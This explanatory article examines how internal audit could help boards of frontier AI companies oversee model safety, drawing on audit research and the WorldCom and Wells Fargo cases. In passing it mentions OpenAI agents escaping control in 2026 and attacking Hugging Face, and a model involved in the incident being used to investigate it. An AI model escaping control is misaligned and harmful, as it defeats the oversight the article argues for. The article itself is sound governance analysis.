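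In the private session, a director asks whether anyone tried to influence the report. The auditor says an executive asked her to call the change a "recalibration" and to leave out the spreadsheet.

The committee refers the dispute to the full board, which orders the company to switch on the safeguards immediately and arrange an outside test within 30 days. Anyone who wants to change a threshold after seeing a result will now need approval from outside the research team. Management's reports to the board must give the test date and release date of every model.

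The board also asks the auditors to check the remaining 28 releases. A sample of 12 is too small to show how common late testing is, and could easily miss a rare problem. If only one of the 40 releases had a changed threshold, the auditors had a 30% chance (12 in 40) of picking it.

In April, the auditors try to release a dummy model with no test result, and the system blocks it. They also discover an emergency override, which a manager has already used once, so they keep the finding open.

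The directors in this story got the information they needed to make a decision, but they got it late. The public was already using all four models when the auditors looked at them. If the auditors had examined the design of the release system a year earlier, they could have pointed out that nothing in it stopped the company from releasing a model without testing it.

### How much could an auditor reduce the board's uncertainty?

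A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how an independent source might help the board. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a serious problem in any quarter, and its executives disclose such problems 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 quarters, 100 have a serious problem, and the executives disclose 40 of these. The board hears of no problem in the other 960 quarters, but 60 of them have one. The executives' silence therefore lowers the directors' estimate of the chance of a serious problem only from 10% to about 6.3% (60/960).

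An auditor who independently catches and reports 70% of the problems that executives don't disclose would report 42 of the 60. That would leave problems in 18 of 918 silent quarters, or about 2.0%. But if executives have captured the audit function and suppress two thirds of its reports, 28 of the 42 never reach the board, which leaves problems in 46 of 946 silent quarters, or about 4.9%.

| Sources of information | Problems the board hears about (out of 100) | Problems it misses | Silent quarters (out of 1,000) | Chance of a problem after silence |
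|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives only | 40 | 60 | 960 | 6.3% |
| Executives and an independent auditor | 82 | 18 | 918 | 2.0% |
| Executives and a captured auditor | 54 | 46 | 946 | 4.9% |

More generally, let *p* be the probability of a problem, *d* the share that executives disclose, and *a* the share of the rest that the auditor reports. The chance of a problem after silence is then

*p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*)].

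With a captured auditor, *a* falls from 0.7 to about 0.23.

On these numbers, even a captured auditor is better than none, as long as the directors know about the capture. If they don't, they will think the risk is 2.0% when it is 4.9%, and may see no reason to hire an outside evaluator or ask further questions.

The calculation leaves out factors that could matter more than the exact percentages. Auditors may be least likely to catch the problems that executives hide well. If they caught only 20% of undisclosed problems, the chance that a problem exists when the board has heard of none would be about 5.1%. But executives who expect the auditor to find a problem may decide to disclose it first. If disclosure rose to 60% and the auditor still caught 70% of the rest, that chance would fall to about 1.3%.

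The auditor also never raises a false alarm in this model. If she wrongly reported a serious problem in 5% of the 900 trouble-free quarters, she would raise 45 false alarms, compared with 42 correct reports of problems that executives had not disclosed, and directors might soon stop listening to her. The calculation leaves out how bad each problem is, whether the report arrives in time, and whether the board acts on it.

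### Internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers

Auditors can find problems only in what they examine, but an employee may already know where a problem is. In the invented audit, the auditors had a 30% chance of picking the release with the changed threshold. An engineer who told them which release to check could have raised that to 100%.

Besides fearing retaliation, such engineers stay silent because reporting a colleague puts their values in conflict with their loyalty, Schuett adds. The information may also be dangerous to spread, for example if it concerns a model that can help with weapons, which is a reason to report it internally. Internal auditors can hear about a worrying model while the company is still developing it, and can advise the employee on other steps to take, including how to protect themselves.

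Many employees could instead call a hotline run by the legal, compliance or personnel department. This may work well for complaints about expenses fraud or a bullying team leader, but the people who answer the hotline work for the executives. If the complaint is about the chief executive's decision to release a model, the head of legal has to decide whether to investigate her boss and what to tell the board. Boeing's system for safety complaints had this weakness.

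With internal audit, the chief audit executive makes those decisions. She can take the complaint to directors in a private session, and the chief executive can't dismiss her for it without the board's approval. Her team can also check the complaint against the test records, which auditors have their own right to see, so the engineer doesn't have to prove anything or copy confidential files. Directors then receive a finding backed by evidence and don't have to choose between an engineer's word and an executive's.

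The engineer may not be any safer, however. Only a few people may know about a test, so executives could guess who talked as soon as the auditors asked for the results. The board protects the chief audit executive's job, but the engineer's manager still decides the engineer's pay and promotion. A promise of confidentiality won't help much unless directors also watch what happens to people who report problems.

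A company could keep its ordinary hotline and have internal audit check how well it works. Auditors must already consider whether to cover the company's ethics and compliance programs when they plan their work. They could sample complaints and check how long each one took, who closed it, and whether any that named a senior executive reached the board. If internal audit runs the hotline itself, someone else has to do this check. It might make sense for management to handle routine complaints and for complaints about senior executives or model safety to go straight to internal audit.

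## How could a frontier AI company set up internal audit, and how many have?

An AI company that wants to follow the IIA's standards still has to decide what its auditors examine, whether they are employees or outsiders, how often they audit and which secrets they may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Francesca Gomez and four colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, compares the options for each decision. They reason from auditing practice and examples in AI and other industries. They did not try any of the options at a company, so their ratings of costs and benefits are judgements.

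### Which risks to cover

An audit can examine the AI model, the systems around it, or how people make decisions about it. Each kind of audit has a weakness that the others can partly make up for.

When auditors examine the model, they check whether the company's tests reveal what it can really do, and whether its filters still block harmful answers when people try hard to get around them. This is the most direct check on the danger, but also the most expensive, because few people have the skills to do it, and it can delay a release. The results go out of date quickly as users find new ways past the filters. Examining how the model behaves also doesn't show whether it is protected from theft.

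An audit of the systems around the models examines, for example, who can use unreleased models, whether monitoring detects misuse, and whether staff could contain an attack. Auditors can use established methods from cybersecurity, and their findings stay current longer than findings about the models themselves because infrastructure changes more slowly. They can find out whether the company would notice someone bypassing its safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

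Auditing decisions costs the least, since it mostly takes interviews and documents. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for cases where the company's safety framework stopped or changed a release. Auditors could also check whether any release went ahead while a recorded safety objection was unresolved. But good paperwork can hide bad practice. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, yet attackers got in through known vulnerabilities that it had failed to patch.

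Gomez and colleagues consider a combination the most robust choice, though it costs the most. The hypothetical audit in the previous section supports their view, since interviews alone would probably not have revealed the late tests.

The auditors choose what to audit by rating each risk and tracing how it could lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, criminals use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditors could audit each of the controls meant to stop them: the test that should reveal the model's hacking ability, the filter on its answers, monitoring after release, the incident response team, and the decision to release the model.

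The sample plan allots 100 days to the hacking test, 100 to the filter and 80 to incident response. If these are days of one person's work, the three audits would keep more than one full-time auditor busy for a year. The sample list of risks also contains four others, so a team of two or three people would have to leave a lot out. Two of those four, theft of the model by a foreign state and help with building weapons of mass destruction, are rated just as high.

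### Employees or outsiders?

Schuett notes that few people know both AI and auditing, so he recommends that a company teach some auditors about AI and some AI specialists to audit. Whoever it hires will have to work out much of the method, because there was no established way to audit frontier AI when he wrote in 2024. He also expects some resistance from staff who are used to moving fast and dislike formal procedures.

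A company can most easily find auditors with technical skill on its own safety team, but they may have designed the controls they would be auditing. A waiting period before they start auditing helps, although if only five people at the company understand a particular test, the auditor may still be judging the work of close friends. Outside auditors are more independent because they didn't build the controls, but they may want another contract.

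If a company's internal auditors are all employees, they get to know the company well, can check for years whether managers keep their promises, and don't need to take secrets outside. But the public may not trust them, because a company that audits itself can seem biased.

A company can hire an outside firm to do all of its internal audit. The firm can start quickly, with experienced staff and tested methods. Monzo, a British bank, began this way, then added its own auditors, and by 2024 did most of the work itself. An AI company might find this harder than a bank would, because the outside firm needs access to some of the most sensitive information in the industry. The firm could also have a conflict of interest if it sells consulting to the executives it audits.

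Gomez and colleagues recommend that the company employ its own chief audit executive, who brings in specialists for particular audits. She decides what to examine and tracks the fixes. She can examine the most sensitive evidence herself and let the specialists work from her answers. She and the specialists need clear agreements, or each side may assume that the other is following up on a finding.

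Anthropic set a partial precedent by having METR review the company's analysis of the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect all the underlying evidence.

An auditor who looks more independent to the public is not necessarily more useful to the board. An outside firm that the chief executive selects and pays may tell directors less than an employee whom only the board can dismiss. The European Union's code of practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance, but lets them choose either an employee or an outsider.

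### Annual audits and frequent releases

Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years, and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits.

The threats change quickly too. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals were using its model in cyberattacks that humans still closely directed. By November, it had discovered a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An audit plan written that summer could easily have had the wrong priorities by winter.

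Updating the audit plan takes little work, mostly by the chief audit executive. Gomez and colleagues think a frontier AI company should do it at least at set points during the year. Repeating the audits takes much more work, both from the auditors and from the safety researchers who have to answer their questions and find documents. Those researchers are often also responsible for making the next model safe.

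They therefore suggest different speeds for different risks:

- Annual audits suit decision-making and stable security systems.
- Audits every three or six months suit the fastest-changing risks, particularly after a serious incident or when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Even high-risk industries rarely audit the same area this often.
- A rapid review can answer a narrow question in six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, though with less certainty than a full audit.
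- In continuous auditing, software checks controls automatically, for instance by comparing every release with the test records. This disturbs staff the least but is expensive to build, and somebody has to audit the software.

When OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, even a rapid review ordered at the first sighting might have finished after the attack on Hugging Face. Continuous auditing would have been fast enough, but only if someone had already configured the software to look for the right signs. Catching such events is mainly a job for the company's own monitoring. Internal audit can check beforehand whether the monitoring works and whether anyone responds to its alerts.

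Auditors can also examine the release process instead of every new model. If they confirm that the system blocks any model without a test result, that finding applies to later releases too, until somebody changes the system. They still need to examine some individual models, because the release process can work as designed even if the test is bad.

### What auditors may see

The standards call for unrestricted access, but each person given access to an AI company's model is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence into four kinds and compare the danger of a leak with what an audit loses if the company withholds the evidence.

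| Kind of information | Examples | Danger if it leaks | What auditors can't do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Mostly embarrassment | Plan audits or judge who is accountable |
| Procedural | System documentation, testing methods | Attackers learn how the safeguards work | Judge whether controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Outsiders learn where controls fail | Find out what staff do in practice |
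| Technical | Model weights, logs, raw test results | Theft or large-scale misuse | Check models and security directly |

Companies have little reason to withhold the first kind from any auditor. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues propose a clean room, a closed computer environment without internet access where auditors can read files but can't copy them or take screenshots. The company would log everything they do there. Only auditors with technical skills would enter it, while the others would work with policies and records on the normal company network.

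Companies can also limit how much an auditor sees and for how long. OpenAI limited both when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether people could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b to make it dangerous. METR based its recommendations on documents about the method and had no access to the model's weights.

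Auditors can answer many questions without seeing the secret itself. They need the access logs to find out who could have copied a model, and they can compare the digital fingerprints of two files to check that the company released the same version it had tested. Secrecy and access do conflict, but in fewer cases than an executive who wants to keep auditors out might claim.

If the company still withholds evidence they need, the auditors may give only "limited assurance" and must explain what was missing. This label matters to directors because a finding of no problems means much less from auditors who read only the testing policy than from auditors who read the test results.

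### Who checks what: the theft of model weights

Besides internal auditors, an AI company's directors may hear about its risks from its safety and security teams, outside evaluators, and specialists paid to attack its network. If these groups don't coordinate, the board can receive several reports on one risk and none on another. Too many overlapping reports also cause what auditors call assurance fatigue.

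Combined assurance means planning all these checks together so that the board gets one overall picture. The standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate with the other assurance providers and to consider relying on their work. Schuett lists several benefits of combined assurance, including less duplicated effort and more attention to the largest risks. But Schuett also notes that many companies struggle to implement it, often because they have not clearly separated the three lines.

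The theft of model weights shows how this could work. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Schuett cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which suggested that frontier developers could not defend themselves against the most advanced attackers. One possible division of the work looks like this:

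| Who | What they do | What the board learns |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure team (first line) | Encrypts the weights and restricts who can copy them | Where the copies are and who has access |
| Safety team (first line) | Tests the model for dangerous abilities | How much protection the model needs |
| Security team (second line) | Sets access rules and challenges teams that break them | Incidents and overdue fixes |
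| Outside evaluator | Repeats or extends the safety team's tests | How much harm a thief could do with the model |
| Outside attack specialists | Try to steal the weights | Which routes worked |
| Internal audit (third line) | Checks whether the other reports are accurate and complete, and whether anyone closed the routes | How far to trust the other reports |

The evaluator measures how bad a theft would be, while the attack specialists measure how easy it would be. If the evaluator finds that a new model is much better at designing weapons, the company may need stronger security even though its network hasn't changed. Someone therefore has to consider the two results together, and internal audit can check that this happens.

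Internal audit can also look for places that nobody has checked. Suppose a researcher copied a model's weights to a separate group of computers for an experiment and forgot to delete the copy. The security team protects only the copies on its list, and the attack specialists test the systems on the same list, so both report that the weights are well protected. Internal auditors could find the forgotten copy by searching the storage logs for very large files.

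If two teams each miss 30% of weaknesses and work independently, together they will miss only 9% (30% of 30%). If they both start from the same incomplete list, the figure could be close to 30%, and the board may believe it has two sources when it has one. An internal auditor who relies on the security team's work therefore has to test some of it herself.

In 2024 Schuett thought AI companies had little assurance work to coordinate yet, because they had outside tests of their models but hardly any checks of their governance. He recommended that they expand both, have everyone use the same terms and danger thresholds, and combine reports where possible. But a combined report can hide disagreements. If the attack specialists think the model weights are easy to steal and the security team disagrees, directors need to see both views rather than a compromise.

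### What AI companies have written about internal audit

The 2023 expert survey found wide support for internal audit at AI companies, but the companies have been slower to commit to it. According to Schuett, internal audit was one item in a broader survey on good safety and governance practices, so the result did not show how respondents wanted to set up an internal audit team.

The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It scores the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 10% for a bare reference, 25% for a partial treatment with few details and 50% for a moderately detailed one. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%, with 100% for an exemplary commitment.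 A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. These are the results for internal audit, for a board committee that oversees risk, and for risk governance as a whole:

| Company | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
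| Microsoft | 50% | 10% or less | 25% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% or less | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% or less | 12% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less | 16% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% or less | 23% |
| Amazon | 0% | 10% or less | 21% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 18% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% or less | 7% |

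Only Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, explicitly commit to internal audit. Microsoft says its framework is subject to its general governance procedures, including independent internal audit, but it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow the procedures. G42 promises internal audits of its compliance with its policy, but these would not reveal whether the policy itself is too weak. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so readers may want to treat G42's scores with some caution. Anthropic describes internal compliance reviews and independent validation of its risk assessments, but doesn't name an internal audit function.

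A company can score 0% and still have internal auditors. Amazon and Meta are large listed companies with internal audit teams, but their AI frameworks give those teams no role. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. A company could therefore be doing better than its score suggests, but it could also be doing worse. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its test results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. The scores also measure whether a company describes a practice, and barely reflect how well it carries the practice out.

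In the table, OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, have the strongest board committees on paper, but neither mentions internal audit in its framework. Microsoft scores highest on internal audit but has no comparable committee for AI risk. None of the 12 companies scores above 25% on both measures, so none has clearly documented both an independent auditor for AI risk and a board committee to receive the auditor's reports.

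Under OpenAI's framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee has broad power to "require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership" for these reviews, but that information comes from the people it oversees. OpenAI also has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and makes recommendations to the leadership, but the leadership can decide without it.

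Outside audits are more common in the frameworks than internal ones. G42 scores 90% for committing to one every year. Anthropic scores 75% for an outside review about once a year, which checks only whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked. OpenAI scores 50% for outside checks of its security and safeguards. These promises could help a board that has no internal auditors, but all 12 companies score 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

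Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 75% on risk governance, compared with a median of 20%, which is the widest gap in any area they studied. They suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk are still being developed. Schuett makes the same argument for internal audit.

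### Changes in 2026

Some of the scores are already old. Anthropic's scores are based on the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it updated in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *voluntary commitments*. Stelling and colleagues didn't score the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 because they considered the scaling policy more comprehensive.

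Anthropic is also preparing to go public and has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. Nasdaq-listed companies need an audit committee, but having one does not ensure that anybody audits the safety of their models.

xAI is an example. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares on 12 June, raising $75 billion, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The main duties of the new audit committee, as set out in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for the listing, concern financial statements, legal compliance and the outside accountants. Internal audit is not among them, although the list is not exhaustive and the board may assign the committee other tasks.

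Besides its audit committee, SpaceX planned only one committee, for pay and nominations. The board and its committees would oversee risk, while management would assess it and run the controls. The audit committee was to start with two members and add a third within a year. Unless the board sets up another committee, an auditor who found a serious flaw in xAI's safety tests would normally report it to these two or three directors, who would also oversee SpaceX's accounts, including those of its rocket and satellite businesses.

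## Does internal audit work in other industries, and how does it fail?

Frontier AI developers have used internal audit too little for anyone to measure how well it works for them, so the evidence has to come from other industries. Its value is disputed there too. When the Nasdaq stock exchange proposed requiring its listed companies to have an internal audit function in 2013, 13 of 16 comment letters opposed it. A common complaint was that nobody had shown internal audit to be worth its cost (Jiang, Messier and Wood, 2020, *The Association between Internal Audit Operations-Related Services and Firm Operating Performance*).

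### Do companies with better internal audit do better?

*Internal audit, alternative internal audit structures and the level of misappropriation* (Coram, Ferguson and Moroney, 2008) examines theft and similar fraud. It combines fraud reports from a 2004 survey of 491 organisations in Australia and New Zealand with the same organisations' answers to questions about their internal auditors. Organisations with an internal audit function were more likely to detect and report fraud than those without one. Those that outsourced the whole function were less likely to do so than those that kept at least part of it in-house. These are correlations, and organisations that report more fraud may simply suffer more of it.

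Lin and colleagues (2011) ran into a similar difficulty when studying 214 companies that American rules require to disclose any "material weakness", a flaw in financial controls serious enough to let a large error into the accounts. Companies disclosed fewer weaknesses if their internal auditors were better educated, checked the quality of their own fieldwork and followed up on old problems. They disclosed more if the auditors graded their audits and coordinated with the external auditors. Lin and colleagues conclude that the first group of practices prevents weaknesses and the second helps to find them. That is plausible, and the timing of the work supports it, but it means that good auditing can lead to either a low or a high count. The directors of an AI company would have the same difficulty interpreting a year in which their auditors reported no serious findings.

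Jiang and her co-authors compared profits at 268 listed companies. All of them had internal audit, but some auditors did much more work on operations, such as looking for waste or advising on strategy. Companies above the median for this work earned a return on their operating assets about 4.5 percentage points higher than the rest. The median return was 4.6%. Successful companies might give their auditors more of this work, although earlier returns did not predict how much of it the auditors did. The data come from a single year, and a simple comparison of 43 closely matched pairs of companies gave only a borderline result.

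The benefit also appeared only at companies that compete by cutting costs, not at those that compete with new products. Frontier AI developers belong firmly in the second group. But the benefit was higher profits, which are not the reason for auditing a developer's safety tests, so the result is little evidence of whether auditors could find a flawed test.

Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, studied misconduct by executives, which is closer to what a board worries about. He followed 617 American companies between 2000 and 2009 and counted accusations of fraud, bribery and other deliberate lawbreaking in government enforcement actions and settled shareholder suits. He scored each audit function on its auditors' experience, training and certification, its size, its relationship with the audit committee, and whether the company used it to train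 future managers. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a yearly likelihood of misconduct 0.5 percentage points lower, from a base of 1.6%. That is a reduction of about 30%, after controlling for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor.

When Ege examined internal auditors' competence and objectivity separately, only competence was linked to less misconduct. This counts against the view that reporting to the board is what makes internal audit valuable. One explanation is that researchers can't observe independence very well. Ege mentions a Nasdaq company whose head of internal audit technically reported to the chair of the audit committee, but a committee member said, "In reality, he reports to the CEO." Another possibility is that independent auditors who don't understand the business find nothing worth reporting.

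Ege could only count misconduct that came to light, and well-run companies may both behave better and hire better auditors. He also found that companies caught in misconduct later hired more experienced and better qualified auditors than similar companies did. Their boards apparently thought more competent auditors would help, but this doesn't prove that such auditors do help.

*Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest thing to causal evidence. It compares units that internal auditors had examined with similar unaudited units of the same company, so differences between companies can't explain the result. The heads of the audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance. The effect was greater at companies whose audit function had been through a quality review.

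Even this study is not an experiment. Auditors tend to choose units that look risky, and units at their worst often improve without an audit. Matching similar units reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The managers also gave the ratings themselves, and they may want to believe that their audits helped.

An AI company could run a better test of whether internal audit works. Its auditors can't examine every team at once, so when several teams look equally risky, the company could draw lots to decide which goes first. Six months later, it could compare the test records of the teams audited first with those of the others, instead of relying on managers' opinions.

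### WorldCom: past the finance chief to the audit committee

WorldCom was one of the largest American telephone companies, and its biggest expense was paying other companies to carry its calls. A company should deduct such a cost from its profit immediately. But in 2001, when business was disappointing, finance chief Scott Sullivan had his staff record part of the expense as an investment in equipment, which spreads the cost over many years. This made WorldCom's profits look far better than they were.

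Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit. She had a reporting line to the audit committee, but day to day she reported to Sullivan. Her team mostly audited operations and left the accounts to the external auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had approved them.

In late May 2002, her team began auditing capital spending and came across large sums labelled "prepaid capacity" that nobody could explain. One of the auditors, Gene Morse, searched the accounting system for the original entries, partly at night so the finance staff wouldn't notice. By early June he had found about $2 billion of doubtful entries.

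On 11 June, Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit until later in the year. She refused and took the matter that week to Max Bobbitt, the chair of the audit committee. On 17 June, the auditors asked WorldCom's controller, David Myers, what justified the entries, and he admitted that no accounting standard justified them. The audit committee questioned Sullivan on 20 June and gave him a few days to defend himself in writing. He persuaded neither the committee nor KPMG, which had recently replaced Arthur Andersen.

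WorldCom dismissed him on 25 June and announced that it had wrongly recorded more than $3.8 billion, made up of $3.055 billion in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002. It filed for bankruptcy on 21 July. An investigation for its board later found more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries, going back to 1999.

Cooper needed a committee above Sullivan, the finance chief, that she could go to and that would listen to her. She also needed an auditor who could search the accounts without the finance department's permission. She had both, and Sullivan lost his job two weeks after he tried to delay the audit. The audit ended the fraud, but the false investment entries had begun more than a year earlier, and it was too late to save the company.

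### Wells Fargo: what the auditors didn't ask

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set its branch staff very high targets for selling accounts and credit cards. Many met the targets by opening accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over these practices, and it later estimated that staff might have opened up to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts.

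The bank's internal auditors looked at sales practices and generally found the controls effective, according to a 2017 investigation for the bank's independent directors. They checked how the bank detected and punished employees who cheated, but did not try to find out why so many were cheating. The directors learned only from the 2016 settlement how many people the bank had dismissed.

In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Wells Fargo's main regulator, brought a case against the bank's former chief auditor, David Julian, and one of his senior colleagues, Paul McLinko. It accused them of failing to plan audits that would have detected the misconduct and failing to escalate the problem. The OCC first sought $2 million from Julian, then $7 million after he refused to settle, according to American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds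 off*. An administrative law judge sided with the OCC, and on 14 January 2025 the OCC's acting head ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million.

Both men appealed. On 25 April 2025, they settled for $100,000 and $50,000 and accepted personal cease and desist orders (OCC 2025). No appeals court ever decided whether the OCC was right about them. The OCC had also imposed a $10 million penalty on Claudia Russ Anderson, a risk executive, partly for failing to credibly challenge the bank's system of sales incentives. It later settled her case without a payment (American Banker, *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*).

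Whoever was at fault, the audits had a weakness, because a control that catches individual cheats can work well while the company's own targets keep leading more staff to cheat. An AI company's auditors could make the same mistake if they confirmed that staff investigate every skipped safety test but never checked whether the launch schedule left time to run the tests.

### Friction

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down and that executives may resist an audit that could expose mistakes they are personally liable for.

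He replies that rushing is expensive too. Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023, though an internal auditor would not necessarily have caught them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* offers a more practical reply. Many developers already let outsiders test their models before release, so some of the procedures for the most disruptive kind of audit already exist.

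Audits can also change behavior for the worse. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) studied government purchasing in Chile, where contracts above a certain value were more likely to be audited. Contracts just above and just below that value are otherwise alike, so differences between them show the audits' effect. Officials who expected an audit held fewer competitive auctions and gave more contracts directly to a supplier, often a familiar one, according to a summary by Shortlisted. Auctions involve more steps than direct contracts, so auditors have more to find fault with.

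These were government auditors, but the same incentive could easily arise inside an AI company. If a thorough test with 50 documented steps produces more findings than a quick one with five, researchers will learn to run the quick one. Auditors can avoid this by treating the choice of a weak test as a finding.

### Capture by management

For *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America. Nearly 55% said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said they had been told to stay away from a high-risk area, according to the Wisconsin School of Business in *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*.

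A global survey in the same year found less pressure. Of 14,518 auditors in 166 countries, 23% said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg, who analysed the results in *Ethics and Pressure*, notes that auditors who resisted sometimes suffered pay cuts, unwanted transfers or dismissal. Only about a quarter of these respondents headed an audit function. This may explain the lower figure, since executives are more likely to pressure the person who signs the report.

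Both surveys are more than ten years old, and neither shows how often the auditors gave in. More recent figures concern funding, and cutting it is a less visible way to weaken auditors. CFO Brew's *Internal auditors had a rough 2025* (2026) reports that in a survey of 373 North American chief audit executives, 45% said their funding was mostly or completely sufficient in 2025, down from 53% the year before. Ordinary cost-cutting could explain much of the drop.

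Auditors may also be lenient with executives without being told to. In an experiment in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), internal auditors were less likely to call a control failure a material weakness if it concerned "tone at the top", the example that leaders set, than if it concerned one specific process. An experiment like this can show that the type of failure caused the difference, at least for judgements about a hypothetical company. A bad example from the top can do more harm than one faulty process because it affects every process, but it is harder to document and riskier to write down.

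To guard against capture, Schuett proposes also bringing in outsiders, including external auditors, specialists hired to attack the company's models, and ethics boards. Executives would then have to influence several groups to keep a problem from the board. The safeguards described earlier, such as the board's control over the chief audit executive's job, also help, and would have helped Cooper, who was investigating the man she reported to.

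### Dependence on the auditors' skill

A company can set up internal audit properly and still hire auditors who miss problems. Schuett accepts this, and Ege's finding on competence suggests it matters a lot in practice. Schuett also looked at what makes audits of ordinary computer systems succeed, such as a tested method, enough time and support from senior executives. He found that AI companies face obstacles to nearly every success factor. Any new audit method could also go out of date quickly.

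Some of the skill already exists inside the companies. Anthropic has a team whose job is to show how the company's methods for making models safe could fail. Such people know where to look for flaws, but they work for management, not the board.

Schuett also expects AI to help, and AI can now read far more test records than a small team could. But the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents had to rely on a model that had taken part in the incident. An auditor who uses the company's own model to judge the company's safety needs a way to check the model's work, such as planting known errors in the records and counting how many the model finds.

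### Do three lines blur responsibility?

Some critics object to the whole three-lines model, in which internal audit is the third line. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the country's banks after the financial crisis, complained in 2013 that the model had given the banks a false sense of security. The Commission said that responsibility had become blurred, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue.

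For example, a researcher who is unsure about a test result may let it through because the compliance team will look at it. The compliance team may then let it through because an expert has approved it and internal audit will check the process later. If the auditors draw a sample that doesn't include the result, nobody will have examined it properly, even though everyone involved behaved reasonably.

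Other critics want to add lines. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto (2015) proposed a fourth line for banks, made up of external auditors and government supervisors. Tim Leech and Lauren Hanlon (2016) argued for five lines, including the chief executive and the board, because the usual scheme gives the people at the top too little responsibility. Their argument fits Wells Fargo, where management set the sales targets and checks further down could not fix them.

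The best defence of the model is that most of these complaints are about companies that applied it badly. If auditors lack the standing to challenge executives, the remedy is to give them more, because removing the third line would leave the board with only management's word. Schuett notes that Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya, whose 2018 article discusses the model's failings, still call it "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed". A company can also reduce confusion about who is responsible by naming one person in the first line for each risk, who remains answerable for it even if others check it later.

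The risk that an audit gives false comfort is harder to address. Schuett mentions a worry that organisations may care more about being seen to have an external audit than about what it achieves, which could apply to internal audits too. An AI company could set up an audit team, tell regulators and customers about it, and give it nothing important to examine. Outside reviews of the audit function are a partial remedy, and they were associated with larger reductions in risk in the study by Carcello and colleagues. Directors can also ask which decisions changed because of an audit in the past year. If none did, the audits may be poor, though the company may instead be exceptionally well run.

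### What carries over to AI

Accounting rules gave Cooper's team a great advantage. Once the auditors had found the entries, they could ask which standard allowed them, and the controller had no answer. AI has no equivalent rules. If an auditor asks why a score of 20% on a set of virology questions is safe and 25% isn't, the head of research will give an argument, perhaps a good one, but the auditor will have no standard to check it against.

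Auditors can do much of their work without such a standard. They can establish whether a test came before the release, who changed a threshold and when, whether the filters were switched on, and whether a manager closed a complaint without investigating it. This work consists of comparing a company's claims with its records, so the experience of other industries should apply almost unchanged.

To assess whether the tests and thresholds are good enough, auditors can find out what evidence the company used, whether qualified people disagreed, and how the company's reasoning compares with that of other developers. They can then tell the board how uncertain the answer is, but they can't certify that the model is safe. But they might keep to the questions they can settle and rate the company "satisfactory" for following a policy that may not work. If the board takes that rating to mean the model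 is safe, it will be worse informed than if it knew that nobody knows whether the policy works.

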